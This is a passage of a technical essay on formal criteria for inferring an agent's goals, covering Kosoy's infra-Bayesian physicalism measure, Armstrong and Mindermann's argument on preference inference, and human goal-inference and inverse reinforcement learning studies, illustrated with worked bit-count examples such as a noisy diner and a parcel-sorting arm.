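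Fear affects the score in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* differently, because whoever applies the formula chooses the prior. With an ordinary prior, the fearful agent looks bad at collecting rewards. If half of the baseline policies collect at least as much, g is 1 bit and the goal of collecting rewards scores 1 − 12 = −11.

All these figures apply only if fear always keeps the agent still. Suppose the agent's corner catches fire, and the expected reward from staying falls to 0.001. If the agent would expect 0.5 from leaving under its ordinary beliefs, moving is worth about 0.005 even after allowing for hell, so the agent leaves. Its policy then includes an escape plan, and the agent could get a high score for the same reason as the guard.

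Making ε smaller can prevent this escape. Leike and Hutter proved that, for any policy of an agent with a finite lifetime, some prior makes that policy the only optimal one until the lifetime ends. If the agent's worst prospect were a reward of one billionth, ε would have to be smaller than that, and the relative-entropy penalty would rise to about 30 bits.

Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior", under which AIXI's actions make no difference to its rewards during a finite lifetime. An agent with these beliefs might stay still because it thinks nothing it does matters. Every policy is optimal by its beliefs, so g is 0, as it would be if the agent had no preferences.

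### Is a low score the right answer?

The fearful agent always stays, so it has the same policy as the rock. One could argue that a criterion for goals ought to recognise the agent, because it does exactly what it should given its beliefs. But the rock's behaviour fits a fear of hell equally well, so if we credit the agent with acting on that fear, we have to credit the rock too.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo proved that any deterministic policy can be explained just as well by a belief of this kind. Their result assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation wouldn't help. They present it as a challenge for the Bayesian approach of Orseau and colleagues, though they suspect that explaining a real agent by such a belief is rarely, if ever, useful.

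Leike and Hutter give another reason not to reward optimality under arbitrary beliefs. The Legg-Hutter intelligence measure averages a policy's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by their simplicity in a chosen programming language. We can choose a language that brings the score of "do nothing" as close as we like to the maximum. AIXI can also score close to the minimum if it uses a different language from the measure. Under ADAM, a contrived language could still give "do nothing" a high score, but that score would always be finite, while AIXI's is infinite in every language.

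The low score seems wrong mainly when we think of frightened people, such as someone frozen on a cliff ledge who clearly wants to live. But most people in that position would take a rope from a rescuer, so their policy isn't constant. The low score applies only to someone who would refuse every rope and stay even if the ledge began to crumble. Behaviour alone gives us little reason to ascribe a wish to live to them, although we might still do so if we knew what they were thinking.

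### Thoughts as actions

Kosoy points out that the physicalist measure covers more than outward behaviour. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the agent has access to a computer. Some of its actions instruct the computer to run a program, and the next observation is the program's output. A policy therefore specifies which computations the agent would run, as well as how it would move its body. Kosoy compares the part of the policy that covers computations to conscious thoughts.

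The framework also attaches value to the computations that physical processes carry out, not to the physical states. An agent can therefore have the goal of working something out and achieve it without moving.

Suppose someone lies motionless in bed and works out the setting of a 50-switch lock that displays a new test every day. If only bodily movements count as outputs, the policy is "always stay" and the score is about −2. If inner speech also counts, the policy has to produce the right setting each day. Opening this lock could score up to 110 bits when we penalized computing time, and silently stating the right setting could score about as much if that goal also takes 50 bits to describe.

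The result also depends on where we draw the line between the agent and its computer. If the thinker's own program does the search, the policy takes 160 bits. If the program is only an instruction for the computer to try every setting, the policy takes about 40 + 6 + 6 = 52 bits and the score is at most 2, even though the same search goes on in the same head. Kosoy suggests treating the computer's power, alongside g, as a characteristic of the agent's intelligence.

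Kosoy requires that the computations an agent appears to run on its computer take place physically, so a rock doesn't become a thinker just because we imagine computations inside it. However, the test in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* can confirm that an idle agent is thinking but can't prove that a rock isn't, because it can never show that a computation isn't running.

Counting thoughts doesn't necessarily raise the fearful agent's score either. The agent might compare thousands of possible plans at every step before deciding to stay, but by its own beliefs, staying without thinking would earn the same reward. "Always stay" therefore still does at least as well, so g is at most about 10. The thinking would raise the score only if it served a goal of its own or sometimes led to a different action.

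A criterion based directly on internal states could take more account of this deliberation. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, match each physical state of a system to beliefs about a hidden outside world, then ask whether the system acts optimally on those beliefs. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe the full state of the world.) A rock with a single internal state could have only one set of beliefs, which would never change. The fearful agent's states could represent beliefs that change as it watches the room, even though its belief about what happens when it moves stays the same.

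## What goals do the criteria find in a noisy human?

Most people, unlike the fearful agent, act on what they want, but imperfectly. Suppose a person who wants to eat healthily picks one of four dishes at a canteen each day. The goal "eat the healthiest dish" takes 12 bits to state, and we measure success by the number of days the person picks that dish.

### Random mistakes

Under the uniform baseline, each choice has a one in four chance of being right, so g depends on how often random guessing would do at least as well as the person. For the simplicity baseline, we assume that "always take the salad" is right on 40% of days and takes 10 bits. The shortest rule that is right on 80% of days takes 60 bits, because it needs some knowledge of nutrition, and the shortest rule that is always right takes 90 bits.

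| Right choices | g, uniform | Score, uniform | g, simplicity (at most) | Score, simplicity (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 200 | 188 | 90 | 78 |
| 80 of 100 | 99 | 87 | 60 | 48 |
| 40 of 100 | 10.5 | −1.5 | 10 | −2 |
| 400 of 1,000 | 82 | 70 | 10 | −2 |

Twenty mistakes in 100 choices lower g by about 101 bits under the uniform baseline, roughly the number of bits needed to list the mistakes. It takes 69 bits to specify the 20 days and another 32 to specify which of the other three dishes the person took on each of them.

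With 40 right choices, g is too small to pay for the 12-bit goal, but a longer record makes up for this. In the long run, a person who is right a fraction a of the time adds this much to g with each choice:

bits per choice = a × log₂(4a) + (1 − a) × log₂(4(1 − a)/3)

Each choice gives an average of 2 bits of evidence for the goal if the person is always right, 0.96 bits if they are right 80% of the time, and 0.08 bits at 40%. At 40%, it takes about 120 choices for the evidence to outweigh the added complexity of the goal, and at 26% it takes about 23,000. Noise therefore slows the accumulation of evidence, but stops it only at 25%, where the person does no better than guessing.

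The simplicity baseline is harder to beat than chance. A person who is right 40% of the time does no better than someone who always takes the salad, so their score stays at −2 however many lunches we watch. But small errors can matter less with this baseline. If the 60-bit rule were always right and no shorter rule reached 80%, a person with 20 mistakes would have the same limit on g as a person with none.

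### Mistakes with a pattern

Human mistakes are often systematic. Suppose our diner takes a doughnut whenever the doughnuts are next to the till, and otherwise picks the healthiest dish. We could call the doughnut choices mistakes, or change the goal to "eat a doughnut if the doughnuts are next to the till, and otherwise eat the healthiest dish". Since the agency score is g minus K(U), a quirk belongs in the ascribed goal only if including it raises g by more bits than it adds to K(U).

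If the doughnut clause takes 15 bits, the uniform baseline gives these results over 100 lunches:

| Doughnut days | g without the clause | g with the clause | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191.8 | 200 | −6.8 |
| 2 | 184.5 | 200 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 165.9 | 200 | +19.1 |
| 20 | 99.3 | 200 | +85.7 |

One doughnut counts as a slip, two are a borderline case, and five count as part of what the person wants. Random mistakes would not come to count as part of what the person wants, because each new one needs its own entry in the list, whereas a pattern needs only one description to cover every recurrence. Under the uniform baseline, any regular bias therefore eventually counts as a preference.

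The simplicity baseline gives a different result for the doughnuts. A policy that satisfies the longer goal has to contain the doughnut clause too, so the clause raises both the limit on g and K(U) by about 15 bits. These increases cancel, as they did for the thermostat's dial, so we can't tell from the score whether the person wants doughnuts or merely gives in to them.

A clause raises the score under this baseline only if it is harder to carry out than to state. Suppose the complexity measure also counts computation, a 50-bit goal gives a person a g of 200, and a more detailed 150-bit goal raises g to 350.

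| Goal | K(U) | g | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short goal | 50 | 200 | 150 |
| Detailed goal | 150 | 350 | 200 |
| Exact imitation of a million-bit policy | 1,000,002 | about 1,000,000 | about −2 |

The detailed goal beats the crude one by 50 bits even though it is three times as long. So the criterion can ascribe detailed goals to people despite its simplicity penalty, as long as they act on the details with some skill.

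That can lead to uncomfortable results. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. If the smoker only lights whatever cigarette is at hand, the smoking cancels out like the doughnuts. But a smoker may also know which shops are open at midnight, save money for cigarettes and invent reasons to leave a meeting. No short rule does all this, so smoking can raise g by more than it adds to K(U) and become part of the ascribed goal. The wish to quit counts for little if the smoker rarely acts on it.

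A reader of Kosoy's proposal raised a related objection. Most people's behaviour probably contributes to human happiness, whether we define happiness as certain chemical states of the brain or in the fuller sense people would endorse after reflection. If people do equally well by both definitions, g is the same for both and the simpler one is favoured. Suppose g is 200, the chemical definition takes 60 bits to specify and the fuller one takes 100. The chemical definition is then favoured by 2^40 to 1, or about a trillion to 1.

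Kosoy's formulas partly guard against this because they score whole policies. Many people would refuse to spend their lives in a vat that kept their brain chemistry ideal, and that refusal counts against the chemical definition even if nobody makes the offer. The refusal and similar choices would have to add 40 bits to the fuller definition's advantage. But if someone would accept the offer out of confusion, the formulas can't account for the fact that they would have regretted it.

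### The goal of acting exactly like this brain

The longest possible list of quirks is a complete description of the person, and we have seen that the uniform baseline eventually favours the goal "act exactly as this brain would". If the program for the brain, slips included, takes a million bits, and this goal gains 2 bits over the baseline on each four-way choice, the gains equal the program's length after 500,000 choices. At one choice a minute and 16 waking hours a day, that takes about 17 months.

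The natural goal also gains bits during that time. If a person is right 80% of the time, it gains 0.96 bits per choice, so exact imitation overtakes it only after about 960,000 choices, or 33 months. A real brain may need a far longer program, but that would only delay the crossover.

The crossover depends on the slips being predictable. If they are truly random, the program can't reproduce them, so the goal has to list them. At an error rate of 20%, the list grows by 1.04 bits per choice. Exact imitation then has a net gain of 0.96 bits per choice, the same as the natural goal, so it never makes up for the million bits needed to describe the brain.

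In an online discussion of PreDCA, a reader pointed out that exact imitation would win once the number of actions exceeded the number of bits needed to specify the brain. Someone replied that this condition might not be necessary, because each action added to a list adds one symbol to the goal, raising K(U) by 1, but divides the probability of a match by the number of available actions. With more than two available actions, the gain from lengthening the list would always outweigh the added complexity.

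The reply gives length in symbols and the gain in g in bits. A symbol that picks out one of four actions takes 2 bits, and matching that action also adds 2 bits to g. With 64 actions, both numbers are 6. A plain list of actions is therefore as long as the gain it brings, so exact imitation can win only if some program is shorter than the list. The original condition was roughly right, although with four actions half as many choices are enough.

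The discussion agreed on the solution, which is the simplicity baseline.

### Why simplicity alone can't separate wants from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann gave the best-known argument that this approach must fail for humans. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, they divide a person into a reward function, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. We observe only the policy, and we want to recover the reward function and planner that produced it.

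Without further assumptions, we can't infer a person's reward function from their behavior. Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy. More data doesn't help, since the argument already assumes that we know the whole policy. Whatever an AI does on behalf of a person whose reward function it doesn't know, there is some reward function for which its regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result, is at least half the worst possible regret.

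A natural response is to prefer simple pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this favours the wrong ones, because three degenerate pairs are barely longer than the policy itself:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the policy regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and the planner picks the most rewarding action at each step.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and the planner picks the least rewarding action at each step.

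No planner-reward pair can have a much shorter description than the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the minimum length in any reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language that gives the correct pair a very short description, but they would already need to know which pair is correct.

A fourth problem is that reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the policy unchanged. The behavior of a person who seeks health competently also fits a person who seeks illness and is consistently bad at it. Reversing a pair takes only a few bits, so we can't use simplicity to tell these two people apart.

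The last step of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is a conjecture that the pair most of us would accept is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their examples is anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers influence our judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of a person's biases would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements about what is rational differ between cultures, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions.

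A critic objected that these points show only that the correct pair is complex, which nobody disputes. The policy is complex too, and the shortest program that generates it might do so using the person's actual wants and biases. In that case the correct pair would be about as short as the degenerate ones. Armstrong replied that the correct pair also determines how biased each decision is, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive this from the policy. The critic's point seems right, since a short program can contain a lot of structure. But at best it would make the correct pair as simple as the degenerate pairs, not simpler, and it doesn't affect the argument about reversal.

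### What the performance term adds

Kosoy rejects this conclusion. Her formulas penalize the length of the goal but not that of the planner, so they don't look for the simplest pair. A bias that takes thousands of bits to describe therefore adds no penalty as long as we leave it out of the goal. This avoids the last step of the argument, in which the complexity of human biases counted against the correct reading.

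We can test the other steps on the diner who is right on 80 days out of 100, using the simplicity baseline and a million-bit policy.

| Reading of the diner | K(U) | g | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants nothing | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Wants to do exactly what they do | 1,000,002 | about 1,000,000 | about −2 |
| Wants to avoid doing exactly what they do | about 1,000,000 | 0 | about −1,000,000 |
| Wants to avoid the healthiest dish | 14 | about 0 | about −14 |
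| Wants the healthiest dish | 12 | up to 60 | up to 48 |

The fully anti-rational readings fail because almost any other policy would better achieve the goals they ascribe. Someone who wanted to avoid the healthiest dish would have avoided it more often by following nearly any other rule. The sensible reading can score about 62 bits better than the anti-rational one, though the two are nearly the same length.

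This doesn't refute the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions that observation can't supply, about what people are likely to want or what counts as approximately rational. They call these normative assumptions. The performance term is one, because it assumes that people's behavior tends to get them what they want more often than other policies would. Most of us would accept this about someone choosing lunch, but it is less obvious for someone with a severe addiction or someone who keeps repeating the same unhappy relationship.

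The performance term also doesn't distinguish biases from preferences. Only the marginal rule is left to do that, and for simple biases it gives either the wrong answer or none. Suppose that "pay more after seeing a high number" takes 15 bits. Under the uniform baseline, anchoring counts as something the person wants once it accounts for more than 15 bits of behaviour. Under the simplicity baseline, the clause adds the same amount to the policy and the goal, so including it doesn't change the score.

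Kosoy argues that if people change an irrational behaviour when they learn about it, it is probably not a basic fact about what they prefer. A policy includes such cases, since it specifies what the diner would do after a friend pointed out the doughnuts. But if the diner then stopped taking them, the goal found under the uniform baseline could simply include the exception "unless someone has mentioned it". The exception adds 12 bits and brings the whole clause to 27, still less than the 60 bits that ten doughnut days in 100 are worth. To use Kosoy's suggestion, we would have to change the formula so that choices made after reflection count for more.

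### How ambiguous is the result?

Kosoy doesn't claim that the formulas recover a human's utility function exactly. She suspects that the utility function of any agent with finite g is somewhat ambiguous, and that we could settle the ambiguity arbitrarily or by choosing cautiously between the candidates. For instance, if the three best goals score 200, 198 and 197 and no others come close, their probabilities are about 73%, 18% and 9%, and a modest change of programming language could reorder the goals.

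This is a problem for the plan to build an AI that pursues a person's goals better than the person does. Kosoy points out that we can presumably infer the goal precisely only when the person is already close to ideal, which leaves little to improve. The AI could improve more on a less capable person, but errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit. One option she considers is to give the AI an advantage by making more actions or observations available to it than to the person.

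We saw with the rock that even an ideal agent's goal isn't fully determined, because Kosoy's conjecture about local equivalence is false. The conjecture said that if the same ideal policy is optimal for two utility functions, u and v, then around any given history

u = α × v + β

for some positive number α and some number β. Rescaling of this kind doesn't change which actions are best, so this was the least ambiguity one could hope for.

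A reader asked whether the conjecture should also allow transformations that preserve only the order of outcomes, such as squaring utilities between 0 and 1. Kosoy answered that it shouldn't, because these change expected values. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure outcome worth 0.6 and a coin flip between 0 and 1. The flip is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent takes the sure outcome. After squaring, the sure outcome is worth 0.36 and the flip is still worth 0.5, so the agent should flip the coin. Choices under risk can therefore reveal how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another.

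The same reader's second question led to the counterexample. If a bizarre position in Go were worth −1.01 instead of −1, a winning strategy that never reached that position would stay the same. Kosoy conceded the point but thinks another version of the conjecture might be true. The same problem would arise for anything a human would never do. If someone wouldn't eat meat under any circumstances, their choices don't show whether they would mind chicken less than beef.

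### How people tell mistakes from changes of mind

People judge each other's goals all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Psychologists have tried to identify these assumptions by comparing people's judgements with formal models.

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 participants 99 short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. Each animation stopped before the dot arrived, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In their models, the dot usually moved efficiently towards its goal, but the models differed in how they accounted for detours.

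| Model | Explanation of a detour | Correlation with participants |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | Random error | 0.82 |
| Goal can change | Change of mind | 0.97 |
| Possible subgoal | Stop on the way | 0.93 |
| Latest move only | Goal is wherever the dot just headed | 0.96 |

The fixed-goal model did worst because it could only treat detours as noise, as the agent-or-device comparison did with the triangle's 66-step route. To fit the ratings, it had to assume that the dots were much more erratic than the other models assumed.

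The most informative mazes had a wall with a gap in it. If the dot went around the wall, participants thought it was more likely heading for goal A, since the gap offered a shorter way to goal B. They still favoured A when the latest moves fitted both goals equally well. The model that used only the latest move could not explain this. When the dot then turned towards B, participants switched to B at once, but the fixed-goal model still rated A as more likely.

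The latest-move model did almost as well as the best one overall, since most of the animations didn't distinguish between them. Baker and colleagues also told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens on their way to a goal. The study therefore shows how people choose between goals, but not how they decide whether something has a goal at all.

*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) reports a larger test with toy blocks. Sixty participants each completed 18 trials, in which they watched one action on a set of blocks and judged which of two final arrangements the agent was trying to build. The paper's model, GenEA, matched their judgements better than a heuristic and a standard robot-planning model did.

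### Temptation and false beliefs

In these studies, an inefficient action was either noise or a sign of another goal. Evans and colleagues added two other explanations, false beliefs and temptation. They modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Someone who discounts this way prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to them now. If both rewards are moved 30 days later, the $110 is worth $3.44 now and the $100 is worth $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the $110 but switches to the $100 when day 30 arrives.

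The test cases were short stories about someone looking for a place to eat. In one, the person sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, not foreseeing the temptation of a doughnut shop on the way, and goes into the shop. In another, the person foresees the temptation and reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the shop.

When 120 participants already knew that the person liked the café, they rated temptation as the best explanation of both stories. Another 71 participants without that background wrote their own explanations, and mentioned temptation less often than other preferences and false beliefs, such as not knowing about a closer doughnut shop. The model's three highest-ranked explanations were the same as the participants' in both stories.

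In a final experiment, 50 participants saw three trips by the same person, who went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long way to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A model that didn't include temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the long way round as noise. Of the participants, 54% said the person preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so this is compatible with an even split. The result shows little more than that people don't simply count choices.

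Kosoy's formulas don't allow this kind of explanation, because they contain a goal and, in ADAM, beliefs, but no rule for discounting. A lapse at the doughnut shop must therefore count as an error, a false belief or part of what the person wants. One could add a discounting rule and penalize its length, but that would mean assuming in advance that discounting is a bias. Evans and colleagues make this assumption when they define the person's preferences as the undiscounted ones.

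Adding the right kind of bias may still not be enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied agents whose discounting makes them change their minds in this way. They found that we generally can't infer enough about such an agent's rewards from its behaviour to identify the best policy for it, even if we know how it discounts.

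A simpler approach uses a single number for how error-prone people are. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training AI models with human ratings, criticises methods that adjust this number for a whole type of situation. If a situation tends to produce biased answers, these methods give less weight to every answer, including those from people who avoided the bias.

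### Biases that leave little trace

Attention causes a different problem, because a driver who skids on ice may have wanted to take the risk or may not have noticed the ice. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who plan well but leave some objects out of their plans. In one example, a driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses one icy patch and avoids another, and a driver with a strong tendency crosses both.

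Researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to ignore traffic cones, ice and parked cars, then tried to infer each driver's tendencies from 125 trips. The tendency to ignore cones, which carried a 10-point penalty if hit, was easier to infer than the tendency to ignore parked cars, which carried a 100-point penalty. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that the simulated drivers usually took parked cars into account anyway, so the bias rarely affected their behaviour. A dangerous bias may therefore be harder to detect from ordinary behaviour than a harmless one.

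Banerjee and colleagues inferred biases by assuming that the rewards were known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes a way to infer both rewards and how much effort paying attention takes. The method tests whether a person's choices are the best available to someone for whom gathering information takes effort. This again relies on an assumption about the planner, namely that people ignore things only when looking isn't worth the effort.

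### Goals inferred from people at play

In most of these experiments, people judged goals rather than pursuing them. But Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, inferred rewards from the behavior of 52 participants crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The standard method assumes that people plan all the way to the end, but theirs assumes that they plan a limited number of steps ahead, and lets that number vary with the situation.

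The researchers tested both methods on trips they had kept out of the training data. They also tested direct imitation, which learns what people do without inferring any reward, and a simple rule based on the time left before a collision.

| Method | Actions predicted, crossing | Actions predicted, highway |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with full planning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Reward with limited foresight | 64.7% | 71.8% |
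| Time-to-collision rule | 48.5% | 79.4% |
| Direct imitation | 68.9% | 79.4% |

A better account of people's limitations improved the predictions by about 9 or 10 percentage points. But direct imitation was still more accurate, and so was the collision rule on the highway. If we judged explanations only by how well they predict, as the agent-or-device comparison does, the highway drivers would look more like devices.

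The difference is larger if we also consider how confident the predictions were. Guessing evenly among the five possible actions gives a loss of 1.61 nats per action. The limited-foresight model's loss was 1.58 for crossing and 1.51 for the highway, only slightly better than guessing. The full-planning model's losses were 15.7 and 4.4, because it gave almost no probability to some of the actions people took. Direct imitation had losses of 0.95 and 0.62.

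The inferred rewards changed less than the predictions did. Rewards from the two methods correlated at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for the highway, and repeated runs of a single method agreed only slightly better. This is encouraging for inferring goals without knowing exactly how people plan. However, both methods assume that people are trying to get the reward, so their agreement isn't evidence against a reversed reading or any other reading that drops this assumption.

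Kim and colleagues also checked whether the inferred foresight reflected something real about the participants. On the highway, more impulsive drivers changed their planning depth more when a car was close ahead, with a correlation of 0.42 after adjusting for their task scores. But this change in depth did not reproduce well between training runs, so the result is tentative.

In the crossing task, the inferred reward was higher for walking forward than for standing still in all ten types of situation compared. Participants stood still more often than they walked forward in six of them. The model with limited foresight also ranked waiting above walking in four, even though its reward was higher for walking. It could therefore explain some of the waiting as a way to get across safely, without making standing still part of the goal.

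## How do the criteria treat behaviour that is only partly goal-directed?

People do some things on purpose and others out of habit. To see how the formulas handle such mixtures, suppose a mechanical arm pushes each of 100 parcels into one of four chutes. It pushes the first 50 into the right chutes for their addresses, then the other 50 into chute 4, where none of them belongs. The goal "sort the parcels" takes 12 bits to state. Saying when the sorting stops takes another 7 bits, and adding "use chute 4" as the goal from then on takes 3 more.

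For the simplicity baseline, we assume that a 60-bit rule sorts every parcel correctly and that no shorter rule gets even half of them right. The arm's policy must also specify when to stop sorting and which chute to use, so it takes 70 bits.

| Ascribed goal | K(U) | g, uniform | Score, uniform | g, simplicity (at most) | Score, simplicity (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort every parcel | 12 | 24 | 12 | 60 | 48 |
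| Sort the first 50 | 19 | 100 | 81 | 60 | 41 |
| Sort the first 50, then use chute 4 | 22 | 200 | 178 | 70 | 48 |

Under the uniform baseline, the longest goal scores best by 97 bits, so the formula counts the reflex as part of the arm's goal. This happens only because the reflex is regular, since a random stretch of behaviour would add as many bits to the goal as to g.

Under the simplicity baseline, the 10 bits that describe the reflex cancel, as the doughnut clause did for the diner, so we can't tell whether the arm wants to use chute 4 or has broken down. The description most people would probably choose, that the arm wanted to sort 50 parcels and no more, scores 7 bits lower than the other two. This is because the description has to include the stopping point, but a policy can achieve the goal without one, by sorting all 100 parcels.

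With the uniform baseline, a goal can therefore include any stretch of behaviour that takes fewer than 2 bits per step to describe, whether it is a skill or a tic. With the simplicity baseline, including a stretch helps only if the behaviour is harder to carry out than to describe.

Psychologists have a more direct test for habits. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes experiments in which an outcome stops being rewarding, for example because the water in a maze has moved. If a rat with little training stops going to the old place, researchers take this as evidence that it had a goal. We could test the arm the same way by making chute 4 crush the parcels. But the goal "use chute 4" concerns only the arm's own action, so no change in the outcome can make it less rewarding. MacDermott and colleagues avoid such goals by choosing target variables that exclude the system's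 actions.

### Two goals in turn

Suppose the arm sorts the last 50 parcels by weight instead of using chute 4. Sorting by weight also takes 12 bits to state and 60 to carry out, and the two sorting rules never assign a parcel to the same chute. The combined goal takes 12 + 12 + 7 = 31 bits to state.

| Ascribed goal | Score, uniform | Score, simplicity, separate rules | Score, simplicity, 40 bits shared |
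|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by address throughout | 12 | 48 | 48 |
| Sort by weight throughout | 12 | 48 | 48 |
| Sort by address, then by weight | 169 | 96 | 56 |

The criteria return one goal with two clauses under both baselines, but its lead under the simplicity baseline depends on how much the two rules share. If they share nothing, the combined policy takes 60 + 60 + 7 = 127 bits, and the combined goal leads by 48. If both rules use the same 40-bit program for reading labels and moving parcels, the lead falls to 8. With 48 shared bits, all three goals would tie, so the criteria would return several goals of comparable weight. Adding a second goal raises the score only if achieving it takes skills that achieving the first doesn't.

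This helps explain why the agent-or-device comparison needed a switching model to recognise the triangle that changed balloons. Researchers who study animals have built more detailed models of this kind. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) tested one, PRISM, on ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. The mice could get water in one place, at most once every 90 seconds. PRISM uses a small neural network to estimate which goal a mouse is pursuing at each step, based on the mouse's recent history, and infers a separate reward function for each goal.

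PRISM found three goals, which Sheng and colleagues identified as seeking water, going home and exploring. The switches between them lined up with events such as visits to the water port. The researchers also tested PRISM on simulated agents that became more likely to give up each time they hit a barrier. The true switching times were known in that test, and in the example shown, PRISM's estimates followed the agent's growing tendency to give up.

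However, PRISM treats every step as serving one of its goals, so it would fit a reward function even to a mouse's habits. The "explore" goal had no dominant target, so it may partly capture behaviour that the other two goals don't explain. The researchers also had to choose the number of goals. Adding goals kept improving the fit, but they chose three because the gains levelled off from four onwards and an earlier study had used three.

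*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) looks for the explanation with the fewest changes of reward, without fixing the number in advance. Its algorithm starts at the end of the run and works backwards, extending each stretch until no constant reward can explain it, then starting a new one. For the arm that broke down, it would need only one switch, but it would explain the second half by a reward for using chute 4.

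### Two goals at once

Animals and people can also pursue several goals at once. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) contrasts two ways to model an animal's changing motives. One is a mix of goals whose weights vary smoothly, for instance as the animal gets tired or full. The other is a series of separate goals that the animal switches between abruptly.

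A cyclist chooses among four routes each day, balancing speed against safety. Over 100 days, she takes the fastest route 70 times and the safest 60 times, because the fastest route is sometimes also the safest. A goal that combines the two takes 30 bits to describe, with 12 for each part, 5 for their relative weight and 1 for adding them. Under the uniform baseline, speed alone scores about 56 and safety alone about 31. The weighted sum scores 170 if it predicts every choice, so the criterion returns it as a single goal.

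The relative weight of speed and safety is less certain. Five bits are enough to specify one of 32 values. If four neighbouring values give the same recommended routes on all 100 days, they have the same g and about the same description length, so each gets about a quarter of the probability. There is then one kind of goal, but four possible weights that fit equally well.

Under the simplicity baseline, a weighted sum of two goals scores high only if balancing them is hard. Abel and Ho show how it can be hard with the example of a rat that wants a big piece of cheese and two small ones. The rat has one best path to the big piece and the first small piece, and another to the big piece and the second small piece. Averaging these paths might send it straight ahead, missing both small pieces, so it needs a new plan for the combined goal. If the cyclist's best compromise requires a 90-bit rule,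 her score can reach 60.

The cyclist might instead contain two sub-agents, one that wants speed and one that wants safety. If they have the same beliefs and reach an efficient compromise, her behaviour may not reveal whether she is one agent or two. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that any policy which can't be improved for one sub-agent without hurting the other then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that when their beliefs differ, the weights instead shift over time towards the sub-agent whose beliefs better predict what happens.

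For example, suppose two sub-agents start with equal weight. One believes a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and the other believes it is fair. Each head multiplies the first sub-agent's relative weight by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so after five heads in a row it has about ten times as much weight as the other. Kosoy's formulas can still represent this with one utility function, because a utility function may depend on the whole history, but the function's description has to include both sets of beliefs.

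Some committees don't behave like a weighted sum of their members' goals. The essay *why subagents* describes someone who likes pepperoni and mushrooms on pizza and won't trade either for the other. No utility function over toppings fits this behaviour, because someone indifferent between the two would be willing to swap. A model with two sub-agents fits well, where one wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and both must agree to any change.

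Simplicity-weighted criteria would probably give this committee a low score. If each of the two members' goals takes 12 bits to describe and the need for agreement takes 5, the committee takes 29. The rule "refuse any swap that loses a topping" might take only 20, so the committee scores at most −9 under the simplicity baseline. Sub-agents can represent almost any pattern of preferences, as a commenter worried, but the criteria partly address this because each sub-agent makes the description longer.

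### A goal pursued only in familiar situations

Suppose the parcel-sorting arm now sorts all domestic parcels correctly but pushes every foreign one into chute 4, which is always wrong. We measure its average success over many possible batches. Sorting domestic parcels correctly takes a 60-bit rule. The rule "always use chute 1" is right for 30% of parcels in any batch, and we assume that no rule shorter than 60 bits does better. Restricting the goal to domestic parcels makes the goal 10 bits longer.

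| Share of domestic parcels | "Sort all parcels", simplicity (at most) | "Sort domestic parcels", simplicity (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 | 38 |
| 40% | 48 | 38 |
| 20% | −2 | 38 |

When 40% of the parcels are domestic, the arm missorts most parcels, but the criterion still gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the goal of sorting all parcels. At 20%, a trivial rule sorts more parcels correctly than the arm does, and the restricted goal, sorting only domestic parcels, leads by 40 bits, although the arm's policy hasn't changed. Under the uniform baseline, the best goal would also include pushing foreign parcels into chute 4.

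MacDermott and colleagues note a similar weakness in their own measure. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a single early choice leads them into different situations. They suggest that changing the environment might distinguish true goals from those that only happen to fit familiar conditions.

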